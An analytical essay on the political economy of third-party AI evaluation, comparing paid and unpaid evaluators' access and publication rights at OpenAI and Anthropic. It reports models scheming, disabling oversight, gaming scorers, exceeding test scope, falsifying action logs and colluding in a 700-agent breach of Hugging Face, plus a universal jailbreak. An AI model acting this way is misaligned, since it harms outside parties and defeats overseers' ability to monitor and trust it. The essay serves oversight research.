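| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version; raw reasoning | No way to check whether the model had learned to evade monitoring |

All of these tests were on OpenAI models, so the table says little about how Anthropic or Google treat evaluators. It also doesn't show that METR's time with the models steadily shortened. METR got GPT-4.5 a week before release. It had 15 days with o3, according to the system card OpenAI published two months later, then three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

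OpenAI gave METR deeper access over time. When testing o3, METR searched the model's outputs for signs of deliberate underperformance, which might not show there. It could read some of GPT-5's reasoning, and by June 2026 it had GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. But METR warned that checking whether future models are simply getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

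The biggest cut in testing time may have come before most of these tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers of o3 less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. METR's 15 days are compatible with this, since testers can get different amounts of time. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is reasonable for tests it repeats on every model, but automation probably helped less with working out what was new about o3 and designing a test for it.

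### The GPT-5.5 verification gap

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify that the model's safeguards worked. The institute had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't test the final safeguards.

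OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teaming campaigns it had commissioned. It reported that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak verified in those campaigns. This doesn't show how long UK AISI's experts would have needed to find a new jailbreak, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute's own jailbreak was among the attacks it retested.

Outsiders took part in red-teaming the model, but OpenAI didn't name them and reported their results itself. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, which is a little too strong given the outsiders' involvement.

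Checking the fix might have taken only another six hours of expert work, as the first search did, plus the time OpenAI needed to correct the configuration. The system card doesn't explain why OpenAI launched without this check. OpenAI may have been unwilling to wait, or UK AISI's experts may have been busy with other work.

OpenAI tested the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, more heavily. It reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, and it kept testing during a preview period. A preview gives testers more time before the full release. But an automated search run by the developer can't replace an outside check, however much computing power it uses.

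### How often reports disclose these conditions

Most readers can't tell how constrained an evaluation was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models, published from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully they described each part of the evaluation process, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. Only seven reports described the testers' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time, and none did so fully. The average score for access and resources was 0.35, compared with 1.25 for what the evaluation covered.

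By these scores, three of the seven reports from outside organisations gave some information about access and resources, compared with four of the 13 from developers, but the sample is too small for the difference to mean much. Only three of the 20 reports gave details of how the testers were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about the people who provided the human baseline, not the main testers.

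None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. That is a serious omission when the evaluator tested an early checkpoint.

The survey measured disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and some later reports disclose much more. METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, shows how late the bug warning came. But Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only two called for reports to disclose testers' access and resources. Evaluators that publish such logs mostly do so voluntarily and, in OpenAI's case, with the company's approval.

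### Why developers set these limits

Competition to release models explains much of the time pressure. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations, and three said that testing schedules conflicted with companies' wish to launch quickly. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max episode looks more like haste than an attempt to obstruct METR, because the developer warned METR about a bug, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted a misleading result.

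Security is a good reason for some restrictions. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. Evaluators can also make mistakes, as Irregular's misconfigured tests showed. UK AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described changes it had made to secure its tests. A developer can therefore reasonably limit who tests a dangerous model and where they run it. But security is a weak reason to refuse a third week of testing to an evaluator that the developer already trusts with a helpful-only version for two weeks.

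Small staffs also limit what evaluators can cover. METR assessed GPT-5 for sabotage of the developer's own work but did not do so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the developer, so extra staff alone might not have been enough. More staff also wouldn't have corrected the configuration OpenAI gave UK AISI, which is already far larger than METR.

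A developer can restrict a test even when it doesn't pay the evaluator, because it controls the only copy of the unreleased model. METR and the government institutes don't rely on fees from developers, so buyer power based on fees can't explain the limits on their tests. METR received early checkpoints and short deadlines, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their joint test of o1 as a preliminary and partial assessment at a particular point in time.

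Paid vendors may still be in a weaker position, because a vendor that turns down a rushed job loses the fee and perhaps the next contract, while an unpaid evaluator loses no revenue. If fees greatly reduced access, one would expect Apollo to get less of it than METR for the same model. Both could see some of GPT-5's reasoning, but OpenAI didn't state how long Apollo had, so the comparison is incomplete.

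The GPT-5.5 launch also weakens the argument that scarce evaluators have a lot of bargaining power. OpenAI launched without UK AISI's final check, even though few organisations could have replaced the institute. An evaluator that is hard to replace still has little control over the schedule unless a law or the developer's own policy makes the launch depend on its result.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its release. In METR's early 2026 pilot with four developers, broader access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. Periodic assessment also removes the pressure of a launch date and can catch dangers from internal use that a pre-release test would catch too late. But it wouldn't have closed the gap in GPT-5.5's testing,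 because someone still has to check each product's safeguards before customers get it.

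## Paid and unpaid evaluators inside OpenAI in late 2026

One way to look for the effect of fees is to compare paid and unpaid evaluators working for the same developer at the same time. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 come close to allowing this comparison. Apollo and Goodfire, which sell their services, are working inside the company alongside METR and Transluce, which rely on donors.

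OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and the public had learned that OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted them to check its safety cases, structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity. Assessors would ask, for instance, whether training rewards deception. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

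Apollo Research had a practical reason to want deeper access. It had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rate wasn't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Records of how a model behaved during training and ordinary work inside OpenAI would help evaluators judge its alignment.

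### Pay and terms

Transluce is unpaid. METR is probably also unpaid, and Apollo and Goodfire are probably paid. These inferences are based on how the three organizations usually work, not on the terms of their pilots.

The table draws on OpenAI's announcement as Mowshowitz quotes it, on statements by Apollo and Transluce, and on NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reports OpenAI's general right to redact confidential information. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

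| | Apollo | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Probably paid | Probably paid | Probably unpaid; may accept computing credits | Unpaid; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff and length | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, with no announced end date | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
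| Task | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; raw reasoning; safety-case documents |
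| Publication | Two public reports | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some become public | Can publish after redaction | Public report on released models only |
| What OpenAI can withhold | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

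Apollo's assessment, with six people for four months (about 100 person-weeks), is large for this kind of work. METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, took one person three weeks. Fees may make a team of Apollo's size affordable, although a donor could also pay for one.

Apollo was probably paid, but the fee doesn't seem to have weakened its right to publish. Its terms explicitly bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. These are summaries of agreements for different work, so the wording may exaggerate the difference. Still, if OpenAI had paid for tighter control over publication, one would expect Apollo to have the stricter terms.

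Goodfire is the least useful of the four for this comparison because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that can refuse that much money is unlikely to be desperate for one contract, but the possibility of a later sale could give its owners a much bigger reason to please OpenAI than any fee.

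### The right to describe the limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to "meta-transparency" as an essential part of the pilot. This is Apollo's term for its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. If OpenAI removes confidential evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It can also list the questions it couldn't assess.

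A stricter rule applies to what Apollo's staff learn from talking to OpenAI's employees. They can publish it only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the parties call an attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off its monitoring during part of a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI wouldn't attest to something Apollo had heard about monitoring. Readers would know that evidence was missing, but not whether the monitoring was allegedly off for ten minutes or a month.

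The right to publicly describe interference and missing access is much better for evaluators than the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts or those METR had for its GPT-5.6 Sol test, both of which required OpenAI's approval before publication. A developer that interferes with a report now risks public disclosure. But the right to describe missing access doesn't provide that access, and an evaluator that wants to return has to decide how bluntly to describe what was missing.

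Transluce, which charges no fee, has a similar right. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will report its requests, which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If both evaluators keep these promises, outsiders will be able to compare the refusals, which no earlier set of OpenAI evaluations has allowed.

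### How the access compares with other arrangements

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends terms for evaluators working inside a developer. They would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to supply anything else they asked for unless it gave them a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions mattered.

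OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The paper recommends roughly this escalation route, which lets Transluce complain to someone other than the people it is assessing. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

The pilots fall well short on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an employee worried about safety would have good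 reason to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The distinction matters for buyer power because an employee who notices something odd can usually follow it up, while a contractor, paid or unpaid, needs the client to agree that it is part of the job.

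The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the hardest restriction to reconcile with the purpose of embedding evaluators, which for Apollo Research includes catching dangers from internal use. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived OpenAI's staff, OpenAI and the board committee would find out, but Transluce couldn't tell the public.

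METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows another comparison. In the March assessment, one METR staff member attacked a subset of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to hand substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

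METR's work at Anthropic in March was a planned test, while its work at OpenAI was an emergency investigation, so the difference in access doesn't prove that Anthropic is more open to evaluators. But fees can't easily explain the difference, because METR takes none from either company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed to an ongoing arrangement, which Mowshowitz describes as employee-level access. In November, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to NPR, it raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds better AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

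### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo brought its own questions to OpenAI. On 1 October, six weeks before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong tests and red-teaming find no tendency to do so.
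- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect any reasoning about it.

The four claims in OpenAI's announcement are almost identical. OpenAI and Apollo may have already been talking in October, but Apollo evidently had a lot of influence over the questions in the assessment. OpenAI decides what evidence Apollo can use to answer them.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Under that interpretation, Apollo could check the first claim for only a fraction of one model's development, and could say little or nothing about internal use, which is a large part of its planned second report.

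OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he described as an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale took Apollo's side in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's brief.

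Meinke wrote about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, so they may partly be describing the same facts. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and OpenAI could have meant to start with one part of one training run and widen the access later. That would still be hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI promised Apollo multiple models and checkpoints, evaluation results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour for the first stage alone. OpenAI did say "selected" models, which lets it choose them. Without the wording of the agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cut the scope or Apollo had read too much into a loose description.

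If OpenAI did cut it, the episode looks like a mild case of hold-up. Apollo had announced the project and assigned six people to it, so it would have lost more by walking away in December than in October. But the loss would have been limited, because Apollo could reassign the staff and reuse much of its preparation with another developer.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo accepted terms that it had already said didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo Research had warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources. It went ahead anyway, perhaps because it expected to get more access once inside. Taking that chance is sensible for a vendor with few possible clients, but it also lets a buyer get work on terms that the seller considers inadequate.

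### Comparing the paid and unpaid evaluators

An evaluator that was probably being paid by OpenAI publicly criticised the company by name while the two were still negotiating. This counts against the simplest worry about fees, that a paid evaluator will keep quiet about anything its client would dislike.

Apollo's complaint about access is weaker evidence that it would report a dangerous model, because a vendor has commercial reasons to complain about access. Publishing two thin reports under its own name would hurt Apollo's reputation, and public pressure might get it better material. An adverse finding about a model, however, would bring Apollo no extra access and could delay a launch. Apollo had also negotiated the right to discuss its limits, a right many vendors probably lack.

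OpenAI's position on oversight gave Apollo some leverage. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations. That argument weakens when one of those organisations says it can't do its job. Chen's annoyed reply suggests that Meinke's complaint had some effect, but also that speaking up can strain an evaluator's relationship with OpenAI even when the contract permits it.

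OpenAI tightly limited access for its unpaid evaluators as well as for the vendors it pays. METR's first assessment covers a single reinforcement-learning run, although METR can set its own priorities within it. Transluce gets six weeks and a handful of models. The main difference in Apollo's case may be that OpenAI had announced something much broader.

One complaint among four evaluators is weak evidence about the effect of payment. If all four were equally likely to complain, there would be a 50 per cent chance that the complaint came from one of the two paid ones. If each unpaid evaluator were twice as likely to complain as each paid one, the chance would still be one in three. The Apollo dispute could therefore have happened even if fees make evaluators considerably more reluctant to criticise a client.

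The four evaluators also differ in more than pay. OpenAI chose each for a particular task, and Apollo's was the broadest, which left the most room for disagreement about scope. Transluce's six weeks had barely begun when Meinke complained. The published reports may allow a better comparison, because Apollo's question about training incentives overlaps with METR's search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. If OpenAI gave both the records of that run, a paid and an unpaid evaluator would be describing the same evidence.

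## Whether commissioned reports contain bad news

Evaluators have published plenty of bad news about frontier models since 2024, sometimes in the developer's own system card. But some findings that sound alarming do the developer little harm and may help it sell the model, so they are poor evidence that an evaluator would publish something its client badly wanted to hide.

### Alarming findings that flatter the developer

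Customers and investors can take a report that a model is dangerously capable as evidence that it is capable. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that such findings suit developers. Evidence that a model can plan and scheme supports OpenAI's claim to be on track to artificial general intelligence, and a cybersecurity risk implies skill at cybersecurity. Developers can promote these results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in the system card. Journalists also help publicise them, since misbehaviour in 1 per cent of runs makes almost as good a headline as misbehaviour in 50 per cent.

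Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 produced bad news that also made the model sound more formidable. When the tests gave o1 evidence that its developers would shut it down for pursuing its own goal, it tried to disable their oversight in 5 per cent of runs. Apollo thought o1 was too weak an agent for this to lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI summarised the results in its system card and released the model.

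METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 was more reassuring. METR judged a catastrophe unlikely, but it also found that the model could complete longer software tasks than its predecessors. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. These results might worry a safety specialist, but a customer choosing a coding model could see them as a reason to choose it.

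Even a finding that embarrasses a chief executive can help the company. In November 2026, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. This was embarrassing for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been calling for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and its future shareholders may have liked the news.

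Leicht's argument is weaker when a capability finding obliges the developer to do something expensive. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, for example, led OpenAI to tighten its security. A developer whose model is close to triggering such an obligation would have good reason to prefer a lower score.

### Findings about misbehaviour and failed safeguards

METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to game the scoring in between 1 and 2 per cent of its attempts at METR's tasks. The finding was awkward for OpenAI, because companies that pay for a model to write software want the software to work. OpenAI still mentioned the problem in o3's system card.

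Apollo went further in 2025, advising Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or for use inside the company, because it schemed so often in tests. The model had forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo's advice is an exception to Leicht's complaint that evaluators rarely make concrete recommendations about releasing a model.

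Anthropic published the advice in the final model's system card. It blamed the behaviour largely on the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and said it had since mostly fixed the problem. The advice harmed Anthropic less than it might have, because readers learned of it after Anthropic had replaced that version. The card didn't include a repeat of Apollo's tests on the released model, so readers had to take Anthropic's word for the fix.

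Government evaluators have published findings that were at least as unwelcome. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed that OpenAI's safeguards didn't work as intended. In August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. Customers would be less likely to see such behaviour under normal conditions, but harming strangers during a test is still bad publicity. Anthropic studied the transcripts and published its own account in October.

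### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has repeatedly found the evidence in these reports inadequate.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

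In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

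Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This is strong evidence that an evaluator can publish severe criticism even when the developer has a veto.

The following month, Anthropic let METR publish less of its work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could share its main conclusions freely in the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published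 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's access still exposed a difference between Anthropic's private and public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

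In all three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or its account of the thresholds but agreed that the risk was low. That may well have been right. Such a review is also easier for a developer to accept, because the developer can quote the agreement and leave out the criticism. Mowshowitz summarised the October review in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk was low.

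### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described an attack by about 700 agents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the public had until then believed that one or two agents were responsible.

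OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they worked on hacking tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR estimated that agents had falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

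These findings were damaging to OpenAI because they concerned its control over its own systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identified the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. Ordinary pre-release testing might not have covered it.

OpenAI was fairly cooperative. METR had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back twice, partly to provide more complete data than METR had for its second draft. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

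The scope was less favourable to OpenAI's critics. METR answered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes, all of which are relevant to whether OpenAI had been careless.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. After comments from OpenAI, METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone. It disclosed in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

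Earlier in the year, METR had made a similar admission about its unpaid pilot with four developers. A paid vendor would have the same worry and could also lose revenue.

### Which findings came from paid vendors

The table lists prominent findings in rough order of their harm to the developer. The levels of harm are judgements, since no developer has disclosed how a finding affected its sales or launch plans.

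| Evaluator and subject | Paid by developer? | Finding | Published by | What the developer did | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on o1, 2024 | Not disclosed | Schemed in some tests | Apollo and OpenAI | Released the model | Low |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | No | Longer tasks than earlier models; catastrophe unlikely | METR and OpenAI | Released the model | Low |
| Irregular on OpenAI models, 2025 | Possibly | Solved some hard hacking tasks; limited help to attackers | OpenAI | Released the models | Low |
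| METR on research speed at Anthropic, 2026 | No | Development about twice as fast | METR | Redacted most of the key evidence | Mixed |
| METR on o3, 2025 | No | Gamed the scoring in 1–2% of attempts | METR and OpenAI | Released the model | Moderate |
| METR on gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | No | No published criteria for a danger threshold | METR, with OpenAI's approval | Adopted 9 of 17 recommendations; kept its thresholds private | Moderate |
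| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Not disclosed | Advised against any release | Anthropic | Released a later version | High |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | No | Universal jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI | Updated the safeguards; launched without a final check | High |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | No | Evidence inadequate | METR | Planned changes to the report | High |
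| UK AISI on Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | No | Actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs | UK AISI | Published its own assessment | High |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No, but free credits | About 700 agents joined the attack | METR | Supplied more data; published its own report | High |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | No, under METR's usual policy | Case against misalignment far from adequate | METR | Allowed publication without redactions | High |
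| METR on the same report's research section, 2026 | No | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | METR | Had the right to redact | High |

METR produced four of the seven high-cost findings, UK AISI two and Apollo one. None came from an evaluator known to have charged for the work. Apollo may have charged Anthropic for testing Claude Opus 4, but it did not publish its policy of generally asking for market rates until later that year.

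The table doesn't establish that paid vendors hide bad news, because it covers selected well-known cases rather than everything evaluators have published. METR posts long reviews on its own website, while a vendor's results may reach the public as a few paragraphs in a system card. METR also reviews developers' risk reports, which naturally produces criticism of developers, whereas a vendor hired to measure hacking skill will mostly report on that skill, however honest the vendor is.

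Apollo's work in 2026 is slightly better evidence about paid vendors, because by then Apollo generally charged for its work. It declined to treat GPT-6 Astra's low rate of falsifying data labels as substantial evidence of good alignment, although OpenAI would probably have preferred a clean endorsement. But Apollo also reported a much higher rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which made Astra look better.

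Irregular's customers published the worst news from its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during tests built by a single evaluation partner. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, while gathering transcripts for METR in August. Irregular, which has accepted part of the blame for such incidents, had its own reason to avoid publicity, but there is no evidence that it knew about the break-ins and hid them. The fourth break-in shows that an unpaid evaluator's request for records can lead to the discovery of an incident that nobody had noticed in a paid vendor's tests.

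### The reports that outsiders can't see

Published bad news shows that evaluators can be candid, but not how often they are. Suppose outsiders know of 12 adverse reports from 100 commissioned evaluations. The same 12 reports would be public whether 12 evaluators found problems and all of them published, or 40 found problems and only 30 per cent published.

The missing reports are also unlikely to be a random sample. If a developer with a veto uses it, it will block the findings it most objects to. Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their criticism only because Anthropic let them.

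Softened findings are harder to detect than suppressed ones. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR then approved the version in the system card. METR disclosed this process, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed. Other problems go unreported because nobody commissions a test that would find them.

Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and researchers could measure it using regulators' records. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the American drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the results published in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made the results look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared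 to have succeeded, while the regulator considered only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

A register of AI evaluations could work similarly. When the parties signed a contract, they would record the names of the evaluator and developer, the risk to be tested, whether there was a fee and whether they intended to publish. Later they would add the date of the report, any redactions and whether either side ended the work early. They could use a code name for an unreleased model, and they wouldn't need to disclose the amount of the fee.

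Suppose the register listed 100 engagements, of which 70 led to a public report and 30 produced nothing public. If 12 of the reports contained bad news, evaluators found something bad in between 12 and 42 engagements, and published between 29 and 100 per cent of their adverse findings. That range is wide, but outsiders couldn't calculate it without the register. They could also use the register to compare paid and unpaid work. If paid evaluators were much more likely to publish nothing after both sides had planned to publish, that would be a good reason to suspect pressure.

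The register would also show which risks nobody had hired an outsider to test. It wouldn't reveal softened wording unless evaluators also deposited their first drafts with a third party that could compare them with the published text. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep a separate record of cases in which their agents clearly violate the intentions of developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. If outsiders could consult both records, they could check whether an evaluator had tested for a problem before it caused an incident, and whether the evaluator had published anything.

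### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the breach.

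OpenAI and the employees it fired disagree about the reasons. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her job and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it.

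OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment. OpenAI hasn't publicly detailed the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

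The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become more afraid to disagree openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, or not mention a useful set of records. The evaluator would then have less bad news to report, even if no one asked it to leave anything out.

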